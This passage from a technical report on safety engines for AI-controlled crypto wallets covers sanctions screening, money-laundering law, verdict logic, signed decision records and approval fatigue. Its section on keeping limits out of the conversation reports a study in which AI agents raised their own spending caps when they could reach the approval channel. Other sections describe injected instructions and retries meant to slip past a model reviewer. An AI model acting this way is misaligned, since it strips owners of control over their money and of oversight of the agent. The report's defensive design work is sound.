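A model may refuse if the owner says that the money is stolen or that they are splitting it to avoid detection. The model needs only the conversation to do this, and it can stop a harmful request before there is any draft to check. But this depends on the owner being candid. "Send 250 USDC to each of these 80 addresses" contains no hint of a crime, and an owner whose request is refused can start a new conversation and leave out the incriminating sentence.

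Models also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. An owner may ask for privacy because of a violent former partner, or mention a theft because they were its victim and want to move their remaining funds. Wording alone is poor evidence of intent, as shown by the withdrawal treated as suspicious in Arbiter's dataset.

Measurements of how often models refuse to help with financial crime are a weak guide to how they would behave in wallets. The 2024 AgentHarm benchmark tested models with tools on harmful tasks, including fraud. Leading models at the time carried out many of the tasks without special prompting, and a simple reusable prompt template made them comply more often. Newer models may refuse more, but the benchmark did not test requests to evade sanctions or launder money through a wallet. The Crow Tech study in the previous section didn't test such requests either, because its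 models were protecting a fund from an outsider.

A refusal by the model also cannot enforce anything, because an owner who can choose another model or send a structured request directly to the wallet's software can bypass it. The checks on addresses and money therefore belong in the engine.

The companies selling agent wallets say little about harm to third parties. Evercode Lab (2026), a wallet developer, compares four of them in a promotional article. Coinbase lists blocking based on "know your transaction" checks, which screen the addresses and history behind a payment. MetaMask offers threat scanning, OKX says it assesses the risk of every transaction, and Ledger relies on the owner's physical approval. Owner approval can't help when the owner causes the harm, and threat scanning mainly protects the owner. The article gives no error rates for any of the four.

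### Who has to screen

In conventional finance, an institution has to identify a customer before the customer's software can trade. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that decentralised finance already lets software-controlled addresses trade without that step. So a swap may involve nobody with a legal duty to check where the money came from.

A wallet company's legal duties depend mainly on who controls the money. In the United States, FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, issued guidance in May 2019 that treats a company as a money transmitter if it holds customers' keys, but not if it only supplies wallet software. Money transmitters must register, identify customers and report suspicious activity. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards that countries then write into law, makes a similar distinction in its guidance, updated in October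 2021.

| | United States | European Union | FATF guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that holds the keys | Money transmitter: must identify customers, keep records and report suspicious activity | Licensed provider: must send details of payer and payee with each transfer | Service provider with full anti-money-laundering duties |
| Software that never holds the key | Generally not a money transmitter | Generally outside the licensing and transfer rules | Not a service provider merely for supplying software |
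| Operator of a website for a decentralised exchange | Depends on what the operator controls, and contested | Exempt only if the service is fully decentralised, with no intermediary | May be a service provider if it keeps control or sufficient influence |

A company that supplies only software has no general duty to monitor its users, but sanctions give it a legal reason to check addresses when it helps to build or send a payment. Every person and company in the United States must avoid dealing with people on OFAC's sanctions list, and OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving that they knew they were doing so. OFAC's 2021 guidance for the industry recommends screening in proportion to risk but does not prescribe a particular tool. EU sanctions bind everyone in the EU.

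An owner who trades their own money through an autonomous financial agent isn't normally a money transmitter, though the company behind the agent might be. Mao and colleagues' description of such an agent as a financial intermediary bound by regulation is therefore too broad. One factor in FinCEN's test is whether a company has total independent control over the customer's money. A company has that control if it can sign alone, but not if it holds only one share of a split key. A service that keeps the key in an enclave and signs whatever the owner's policy permits is harder to classify.

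The EU regulates self-hosted wallets, whose owners keep their own keys, through the crypto service providers that deal with them. Under Regulation 2023/1113, before a provider sends more than €1,000 to a self-hosted address for a customer, it must assess whether the customer controls that address. Since January 2026, providers have also had to collect data on customers' identities and transactions for the tax authorities. According to BTC-ECHO's *Trump greift durch* (2026), this duty doesn't directly cover self-hosted wallets, and the EU did not adopt a proposed €1,000 limit on transactions with them.

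National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026) describes two similar US proposals that FinCEN dropped on 5 October 2026. One, from 2020, would have required banks and money services businesses to keep records of transactions above $3,000 with self-hosted wallets, and to report totals above $10,000, whether in one transaction or several within 24 hours. The other, from 2023, would have required reports on international mixing. Its list of mixing techniques included using single-use wallets and exchanging one cryptocurrency for another. The running example also makes such an exchange, although an ordinary swap doesn't hide anything.

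Neither proposal took effect, so the withdrawals did not change existing duties. Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule* (2026) notes that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and OFAC's sanctions still apply. Stablecoin issuers, who can freeze tokens wherever the tokens are held, will face new duties. The accounting firm BDO (2026) expects a final rule on issuers' anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes to take effect by 18 January 2027.

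### Tornado Cash and the limits of liability

Tornado Cash was a test case for how far these duties reach when no company holds the money. Users deposit a fixed amount of ETH in a contract and later withdraw it to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. Nobody can change the main contracts, but people built and maintained a website for them.

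OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority, because contracts that nobody can own or change are not property it can block. The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026) reports that Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

That ruling did not decide whether the people behind the service had committed crimes. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, with conspiring to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate sanctions. They alleged that he knowingly helped criminals hide over $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of the money transmission charge but could not agree on the other two.

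In April 2026, the judge heard arguments on whether to overturn Roman Storm's one conviction and acquit him. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, the defence argued that a developer who maintains a lawful service for ordinary people is not an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. Prosecutors replied that Storm had helped the launderers and profited from them. The judge did not rule at the hearing. The prosecution had asked for an October retrial on the two undecided charges, and an observer in court said the judge was looking at dates towards the end of the year.

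A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed.

After the US case, a wallet company can't safely rely on the defence that it doesn't control users' money. The jury convicted Storm of a money-transmission offence even though the contracts, not Storm, held users' deposits. But Storm ran a service whose purpose was to hide the origin of payments, and prosecutors said he knew who was using it. A general wallet that blocks listed addresses is in a much stronger position, even if its screening misses some. Congress hasn't drawn a clearer line. In September 2026, a Senate motion to take up the Clarity Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets, received 49 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Clarity Act* (2026).

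### The dispute over blocking

Supporters of screening can cite the Binance theft, which is much stronger evidence for freezing by stablecoin issuers than for screening by wallets. Companies froze over $2 billion that the thieves could otherwise have spent, and issuers did nearly all of that freezing. An issuer can stop a token wherever it is, while a wallet can stop only the transactions that pass through it. Speed also matters, because most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes. A wallet that refuses a listed address still makes laundering less convenient.

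Critics object first to the effect on innocent people. FinCEN partly accepted this objection when it withdrew the mixing proposal, citing a possible "chilling effect on legitimate activity", though it still believes that criminals use mixers to obstruct investigations. Coin Center, an advocacy group, had argued that the proposal covered privacy techniques that ordinary users rely on. On a public ledger, anyone who pays the web designer can look up her balance and her other payments, so she has an honest reason to use a new address for each client. Tracing software may treat that as a sign of concealment.

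Screening can also reduce privacy directly. Checking an address against a downloaded list keeps the payment details on the owner's device, but a tracing service must receive the address, often with enough information to connect it to a person.

Another objection is that private blocking has few of a court's safeguards. In November 2026 the US Justice Department obtained a court order to freeze or seize $1.2 billion of the Binance money, according to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*. A judge reviewed that request, and the people affected can challenge the order. If a tracing company gives the web designer a score of 40%, she may never learn which rule produced it, and the next wallet she tries may use the same supplier. However, courts are too slow to stop a transfer that takes seconds.

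Determined criminals can use another tool, so the people most likely to stay with a screened wallet are honest owners and careless offenders. This weakens the case for intrusive screening, which burdens everyone who stays, more than the case for a check against an official list, which hardly burdens honest owners.

The four checks therefore shouldn't all be able to block a payment on their own. An exact match with a current sanctions list is enough to justify a refusal, and so is a payment made up mostly of money that came directly from an address named in a recent theft. Distant exposure, an unusual pattern or a model's output flagging the payment as suspicious is wrong too often to justify a refusal alone. Any of these could justify a closer look or a question to the owner, though a thief can lie about the money.

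## Refusing, asking the owner and stopping

The engine must turn the results from the policy, the decoder and the simulation, and possibly from a model reviewer and a screening service, into one of five verdicts: allow, allow with conditions, ask the owner, refuse, or stop all activity. It must also enforce that verdict, because the checks achieve little if a refused draft can go through on a later attempt or by another route to the key.

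### Combining the results

In the procedure below, each check returns one of six results:

- PASS: the check found no problem.
- CONDITION: the draft is acceptable if the chain enforces a stated post-condition.
- OWNER: the policy leaves this decision to the owner.
- FAIL: the draft breaks a rule.
- MISSING: the check could not finish.
- ALARM: someone else may control the wallet, a key or the engine itself.

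```
decide(draft, request, policy, approval):
    if a stop is in force:
        return REFUSE(reason: stopped)

    results = run all required checks, each with a time limit
    treat late, outdated or unreadable results as MISSING

    if any result is ALARM:
        block the signer
        return STOP(reasons)
    if any result is FAIL:
        return REFUSE(reasons)
    if any result is MISSING:
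        return REFUSE(reasons, try again later)

    final  = draft plus any post-conditions it still lacks
    digest = hash(final)

    if any result is OWNER, and approval does not cover
       this digest and these reasons:
        return ASK THE OWNER(final, reasons)

    if the engine cannot reserve the amount for this request:
        return REFUSE(reason: budget or repeated request)

    if final has post-conditions:
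        return ALLOW WITH CONDITIONS(digest, expiry)
    return ALLOW(digest, expiry)
```

The engine requires every check to pass. If it averaged the results, a high score on nine checks would outweigh an unlimited allowance found by the tenth. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) applies the same rule to withdrawals from an exchange. Its protocol requires seven conditions, including a valid instruction from the customer, a transaction that matches it exactly and a reserved budget. If any required evidence is unavailable, the withdrawal waits.

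After the owner approves a draft, the engine runs the procedure again on the same bytes, since prices may have moved. The approval settles only the questions the owner saw. If a new problem has appeared, the engine refuses or asks again.

In the running example, a swap with an exact allowance gets the verdict "allow with conditions": no more than 500 USDC may leave the wallet, and at least 0.1974 ETH must arrive. The engine refuses the unlimited allowance. It gives a stop verdict when there is evidence that later drafts are also in danger, such as a change to the wallet's code that nobody requested. Some designs have no stop verdict. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, the signer responds to each action with allow, flag, ask or deny.

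### When a check cannot finish

Failing closed has a different meaning for each service the engine depends on.

| Service that fails | What the engine no longer knows | What could happen if it continued | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed | Whether 0.198 ETH is a fair minimum | A dishonest pool underpays | Try an independent feed, then refuse |
| Node | Balances, contract code and the draft's effects | An extra transfer goes unnoticed | Try another company's node, then refuse |
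| Screening service | Whether the recipient has links to a theft | The wallet pays a known thief | Check a recent local copy of the official list, and refuse if the policy requires more |

An outdated result can be as dangerous as a missing one, so each result needs a time stamp and a maximum age. If a check is missing, the engine also shouldn't ask the owner to decide instead. The owner usually knows less than the service that provides the check, and an attacker able to overload a price feed could choose when the engine asks the owner rather than refusing.

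If the three services each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are working at once about 99.7% of the time. Without backups, the wallet therefore can't trade for about two hours a month. These outages may come when prices are moving quickly, because demand on price feeds and nodes is highest then.

The engine can also crash, which is safe only if the signer requires proof of an "allow" verdict before signing. A signer that signs unless the engine sends a refusal will sign every transaction it receives during a crash.

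### Tying the signature to the verdict

Keeping the key secret doesn't stop the signer from misusing it. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports Binance's preliminary finding that the attacker reached an internal service through an engineer's laptop and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no evidence of leaked private keys. If this account is right, the exchange's signing system produced genuine signatures for withdrawals that no customer had requested. An AI wallet has the same weakness if the model, or malicious software near it, can send requests straight to the signer.

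In the protocol by Syed and colleagues, a separate service confirms the payment details with the customer and sends them directly to the programs that control signing. The exchange's main system only proposes the transaction. Each signer decodes the proposed bytes and computes the digest itself, ignoring any digest from the main system, so it detects any change made after the check.

A Python version of part of this protocol rejected 1,200 bad requests and accepted 3,000 valid ones. In 20 trials, 64 simultaneous requests never exceeded a shared budget of 100 units. When the attacker controlled the source of customer instructions, harmful requests passed, but the budget still limited them. The records were all artificial, and the program neither decoded real transactions nor connected to a blockchain. The tests therefore checked the protocol's logic but provide little evidence of how a working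 wallet would perform.

The verdict also needs a short expiry time, such as one minute. Without one, the model could present the verdict six hours later, when ETH has fallen to $2,000, and the old minimum of 0.198 ETH would let a dishonest pool keep about $104.

The verdict's expiry has no effect on a signature that the signer has already released. The swap's calldata contains a deadline that the exchange enforces, so the engine can set that deadline close to the expiry. A plain payment has no deadline. To cancel one, the owner has to get another transaction with the same nonce into a block first.

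### The Policy Decision Record

Algithami proposes a standard form for the proof that a signer should demand. The Policy Decision Record is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed statements that one computer system passes to another. The agent sends its structured request to the policy engine, receives the record, and gives both to the signer. The signer then takes five steps:

1. Verify the record's signature with the policy engine's public key.
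2. Check that the record names this signer as its intended recipient.
3. Check that the record has not expired.
4. Hash the structured request again and compare the result with the hash in the record.
5. Apply any tighter limits that the policy engine added, such as a lower amount or an earlier deadline.

Comparing the hashes stops an agent from getting approval for one request and then presenting a different one. But none of the five steps checks that the decision is an approval, so a correctly signed refusal would pass them all. In the survey's workflow, the engine issues a record only after approving a request, but the format also allows refusals, so the signer has to check the decision field. The signer also has to keep track of which records it has used, or the agent could present one approval twice before it expires.

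The table fills in a record for the draft with the unlimited allowance. The last four rows are additions to the proposal.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `alg`, `typ` | ES256, PDR+JWT | The signature method and the type of record |
| `iss` | The wallet's policy engine | Who decided |
| `sub` | The owner's account | Whose money it is |
| `aud` | The wallet's signer | Makes the record useless to any other signer |
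| `iat` | 1796119200 | Time of issue, 10:00:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| `exp` | 1796119260 | Expiry, one minute later |
| `intent_hash` | Hash of the request to swap 500 USDC for at least 0.198 ETH | Ties the record to the request |
| `decision` | REJECT | The outcome |
| `bound_constraints` | None | Tighter limits, for use with an approval |
| Signature | Made with the policy engine's key | Reveals any later change |
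| Added: transaction digest | Hash of the batch with the unlimited allowance | Ties the record to the exact bytes |
| Added: policy version | 14 | Identifies the rules that applied |
| Added: reason code | ALLOWANCE_EXCEEDS_SALE | Why the engine refused |
| Added: details | Requested: unlimited. Permitted: 500 USDC | What to change |

The transaction digest is the most important addition. The structured request has no field for allowances, so the harmless draft and the refused one have the same `intent_hash`. Under the original format, an approval for the swap would cover both.

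The extra fields also matter to anyone investigating a loss. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three answers to whether an agent followed a rule: it did, it didn't, or nobody can tell from the record. Without details of the allowance, an investigator couldn't tell whether the engine had ever approved an excessive one.

### Reasons, repeated attempts and splitting

If a refusal doesn't include a reason, the model might change the exchange or the amount when only the allowance was wrong. With the code in the table, ordinary software can redraft the swap with an allowance of 500 USDC without involving the owner. If the owner does have to act, the message should be plain: "This would let the exchange take all your USDC, now or later. Your rules permit 500."

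Detailed reasons can also help a thief who controls the model. Revealing that a payment exceeded a written cap does little harm, but revealing that a pattern detector flags the eighth transfer in an hour is riskier, because the thief will then keep to seven an hour. The engine can give the model a general code and send the full explanation to the owner separately.

Repeated attempts matter most for checks that don't always give the same answer. If a harmful draft has a 5% chance of getting past a model reviewer on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. The engine should record a refusal and apply it to every later draft with the same effects until someone has dealt with the reason. A new draft with an exact allowance removes the reason for refusing the swap, so it can pass.

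To recognise a repeat, the engine has to compare what the drafts do. "Swap 500 USDC" and "turn a sixth of my dollars into ether" may produce identical transactions. If the engine has just refused a payment of 500 USDC, five payments of 100 USDC to the same address should count as a repeat of it. The engine also has to assign the request's identifier itself, since a model could invent a new one for each attempt. Syed and colleagues apply the same principle to the budget, where a retry keeps the original charge and a replacement transaction needs an explicit rule for what it adds.

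### What to ask the owner

Asking the owner is worthwhile when they have information the engine lacks, such as whether an unfamiliar address belongs to their new landlord. If the policy forbids a draft transaction, the engine should refuse it without offering an override, because a limit the owner can override with one tap gives little protection. The owner's assurance is also not enough to clear a match with a sanctions list.

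The screen should describe the exact transaction that the signer will sign. If the engine asks about the running example because the owner has never used the exchange, the screen needs at least these lines:

- 500 USDC leaves the wallet.
- At least 0.1974 ETH arrives at the owner's address, which the screen gives in full.
- Nobody keeps an allowance afterwards.
- Control of the account does not change.
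- Gas costs up to 0.001 ETH on Ethereum's main network.
- Reason for asking: this wallet has never used the exchange.
- The approval expires at 10:05.

European banks have a similar duty. Syed and colleagues cite EU payment rules that require the code authorising a payment to be specific to its amount and payee. The code becomes invalid if either changes.

### What Bybit's signers approved

In the 2025 theft from Bybit, the approval step failed. The exchange kept the money in a smart-contract wallet made by a company called Safe, and at least three people had to sign each transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that attackers had altered Safe's website through a developer's computer. The web page apparently showed the signers the routine transfer they expected, but their signing devices received a transaction that gave the attackers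 control of the wallet.

The devices could have shown the difference, but not in a form that most people could read. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the two versions and found that they looked alike except for a few technical fields, including a number that would make the wallet run another contract's code as its own. Even a careful signer might have accepted that number, because Bybit had legitimately approved an operation of the same type in January. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last, and the security company CertiK reports that he admitted not checking the data on his device.

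Bybit required three signatures, but all the signers relied on the same web page, so their approvals weren't independent checks. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification before approval among the weaknesses that made the theft possible. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point says in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM) that such systems often look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction obtained by deception may appear normal.

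Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service comparing each transaction with a written policy might have prevented the theft from Bybit. The rule could have been very simple, since a routine transfer doesn't need to change the wallet's code. They also think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet contract that could only send ETH and tokens, because devices could then have displayed every transaction in readable form.

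### A standard for readable displays

The industry calls approving unreadable data "blind signing". To replace it, *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard file that specifies how a wallet should display calls to a contract. The file lists the chains and addresses it applies to, and the wallet must confirm that they match the transaction. For each function, the file also gives a short description and a format for each value, so that 500,000,000 appears as 500 USDC.

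The draft standard recommends joining the descriptions in a batch with "and". The running example would read roughly as "Approve the exchange to spend 500 USDC and swap 500 USDC for at least 0.198 ETH". An unlimited allowance would change the first half, so an attentive owner could notice it.

But the standard's own sample wording for `swapExactTokensForETH` leaves out who receives the ETH, so a draft that sent the ETH to a thief would produce the same sentence. Castillo and colleagues recommend that wallets also show the individual fields, or at least make them easy to open. A wallet run by a language model should show the recipient on the main screen.

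The display also depends on outside information. A false file could describe a dangerous call as harmless, or a worthless token could use a trusted symbol. The draft standard requires wallets to warn the owner when they can't verify such information, for example with the words "Unknown token". It leaves running a public registry to others. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced such a registry in May 2026, with the Ethereum Foundation as its steward. Anyone can submit a file, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust.

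Bruikman cites the Bybit theft as one reason for the project. The altered transaction in that theft called the attackers' own contract, which presumably had no reviewed file, so a wallet following the draft standard should have warned the signers. A safety engine can go further and refuse any transaction it can't display readably. Even an accurate display only translates the call, so the owner still needs to see the simulated effects.

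### Approval fatigue

Owners who see many harmless questions may stop reading them. Good measurements for wallets seem to be lacking, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

The developer site Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was promoting that classifier, though, and people may take more care with their own money than with commands on a computer.

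Suppose the engine in the earlier illustration, which stopped 94 harmful drafts and about 2,500 harmless ones, asked the owner about all of them instead of refusing. An owner who rejected 13.6% of the harmful drafts would stop 13 of the 94. At the 88% that Peng and colleagues measured for people given written explanations, the owner would stop 83. The lower rate may be the better guide, because the owners would face thousands of questions.

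Asking about a plan might work better than asking about each transaction. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the coding assistant's plans, which suggests they read them, although they may reject a plan because they want a different approach. A wallet owner could approve a plan to buy ETH with up to 500 USDC every Friday until the end of March, through one exchange and at no more than 1% below the market rate. The engine would then enforce those terms without asking each week.

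### Keeping limits out of the conversation

The parsing layer should have no function that loosens the policy, because a request in the chat may come from a thief or an injected instruction. The owner loosens the policy in a separate app or on a hardware device. The engine can delay the change for a day and send a notice, which gives the real owner time to object. Stricter limits can take effect immediately.

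Approvals and policy changes need a channel that the agent can't use, which rules out any app, account or device it can access. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents often raised their own spending caps when they could access the approval channel.

Old copies of the policy can also loosen limits. If an administrator restores last month's backup after a crash, the engine might return to a cap that the owner has since lowered. Syed and colleagues require a history of policies that only moves forward, so a signer that has received version 14 rejects verdicts made under version 13.

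### Revoking permissions and stopping the wallet

Refusing new drafts doesn't cancel permissions that the owner has already given. If the owner gave an exchange's contract an unlimited USDC allowance in March and someone finds a flaw in that contract in June, the owner's USDC is still exposed. The engine needs a list of the wallet's allowances and session keys, including those from before it was installed, and a tested way to cancel each one.

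The owner cancels an allowance by sending a transaction that sets it to zero, and cancels a session key by calling the smart-contract wallet. Both cost gas, so an owner with no ETH in the wallet can't cancel either one unless someone else pays. Setting an allowance takes about 55,000 units of gas, which costs 0.011 ETH at the high gas price in the Ethereum documentation's example. The cancellation takes effect only when it is included in a block, and a thief may use the permission before then. Algithami treats immediate revocation as the main way to contain a compromise, and short-lived keys as the protection when revocation comes late. The survey found that support for recovery was uneven among the systems it compared.

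A stop control must work without the model, because a model that has crashed or is following a thief's instructions may not act on "stop everything" typed in the chat. A button in a separate app should reach the signer directly, and a smart-contract wallet can have its own pause function in case the signer's company is offline. A friend could hold a key that can only pause the wallet, since misusing it would cause inconvenience but not theft. Syed and colleagues warn against letting a pause function become a way to transfer funds without limits.

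After a stop, the order of work matters:

1. The signer releases no more signatures.
2. The owner's software finds signed transactions that are still waiting and tries to replace them.
3. The owner cancels the agent's session keys, then any dangerous allowances.
4. The owner finds the cause before restarting the agent through the separate channel.

The engine can also trigger a stop itself. Coinbase's automatic stop, described earlier, responds to a loss. An on-chain transaction that the engine never approved is stronger evidence of a compromise than a loss, because it means someone has another way to sign. The thief may have a copy of the key, in which case blocking the signer won't help. The owner then has to move the funds to a new account, or replace the key if a smart-contract wallet holds them.

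### What refusals cost

Delay can be expensive for someone with a loan. Suppose an owner has deposited 2 ETH in a lending contract and borrowed 3,500 USDC. If the debt exceeds 80% of the ETH's value, which happens when the price of ETH falls below $2,187.50, the contract lets anyone liquidate the loan by repaying part of it and taking some of the ETH at a discount.

With ETH at $2,200, the owner asks to repay 500 USDC, which would lower the danger point to $1,875. The engine refuses because the price feed has failed. ETH then falls to $2,150, and a stranger repays 1,750 USDC in return for $1,837.50 of ETH, which is 5% more than the repayment. The refusal has cost the owner $87.50.

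To judge this repayment, the engine needed to confirm that the transaction called the right function on the right lending contract, named the owner's address as the borrower, and repaid no more than the debt. It didn't need a price. A good policy can require fewer checks for repayments and give repayments a separate budget that earlier trades can't use up. The engine still fails closed if any of those checks can't finish.

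A stop affects every transaction at once. After its October theft, Binance kept withdrawals closed until 1 November, and customers then took out $4.65 billion in the first 9.5 hours, according to The Block's *Binance*. Bitget, another exchange, took about four days to reopen bitcoin withdrawals after an incident in September and eight days to restore all assets. A customer with a repayment due while withdrawals were closed would have had to find the money elsewhere. Owners who can repay loans with their own key, outside the agent's control, are less exposed to a long stop.

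Frustrated owners may also switch the engine off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that disables all the coding assistant's permission prompts as one of two ways users avoid approval fatigue. MetaMask's less restrictive trading mode offers wallet owners a partial equivalent. Suppose, using invented rates, that a strict engine stops 94% of harmful drafts but 30% of owners turn it off, while a milder engine stops 85% and only 5% turn it off. If attacks fall evenly on all owners, the strict engine stops 66% of them and the milder one 81%. A developer who measures only the engine's accuracy will miss this effect. Letting owners relax one rule for one contract, for a limited time, gives them an alternative to switching the engine off.

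### Correcting mistaken refusals

The right correction depends on why the engine refused.

| Cause | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A check could not finish | The price feed is down | The engine tries again when the feed returns |
| The rule is too narrow | The owner wants to use a new exchange | The owner changes the policy through the separate channel |
| The data is wrong | An old sanctions list still includes a removed address | The wallet company updates the data and checks the draft again |
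| The judgement is wrong | A model reviewer distrusts a genuine bridge | The owner approves that exact draft once |

Wrong data is the hardest problem for an owner to correct. In a case like that of the web designer in the previous section, the wallet company should tell the owner which supplier scored her wallet and under which rule. It should also have someone who can examine her evidence, and set a deadline for answering her.

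Thieves will try to use the same route, perhaps by asking the company to clear an address they control. A correction should therefore remove only the reason for refusal that someone has examined, and the draft should go through all the other checks again. Developers can keep each confirmed mistake as a test case, to measure the rate of false refusals and check that new versions of the engine don't repeat the mistake.
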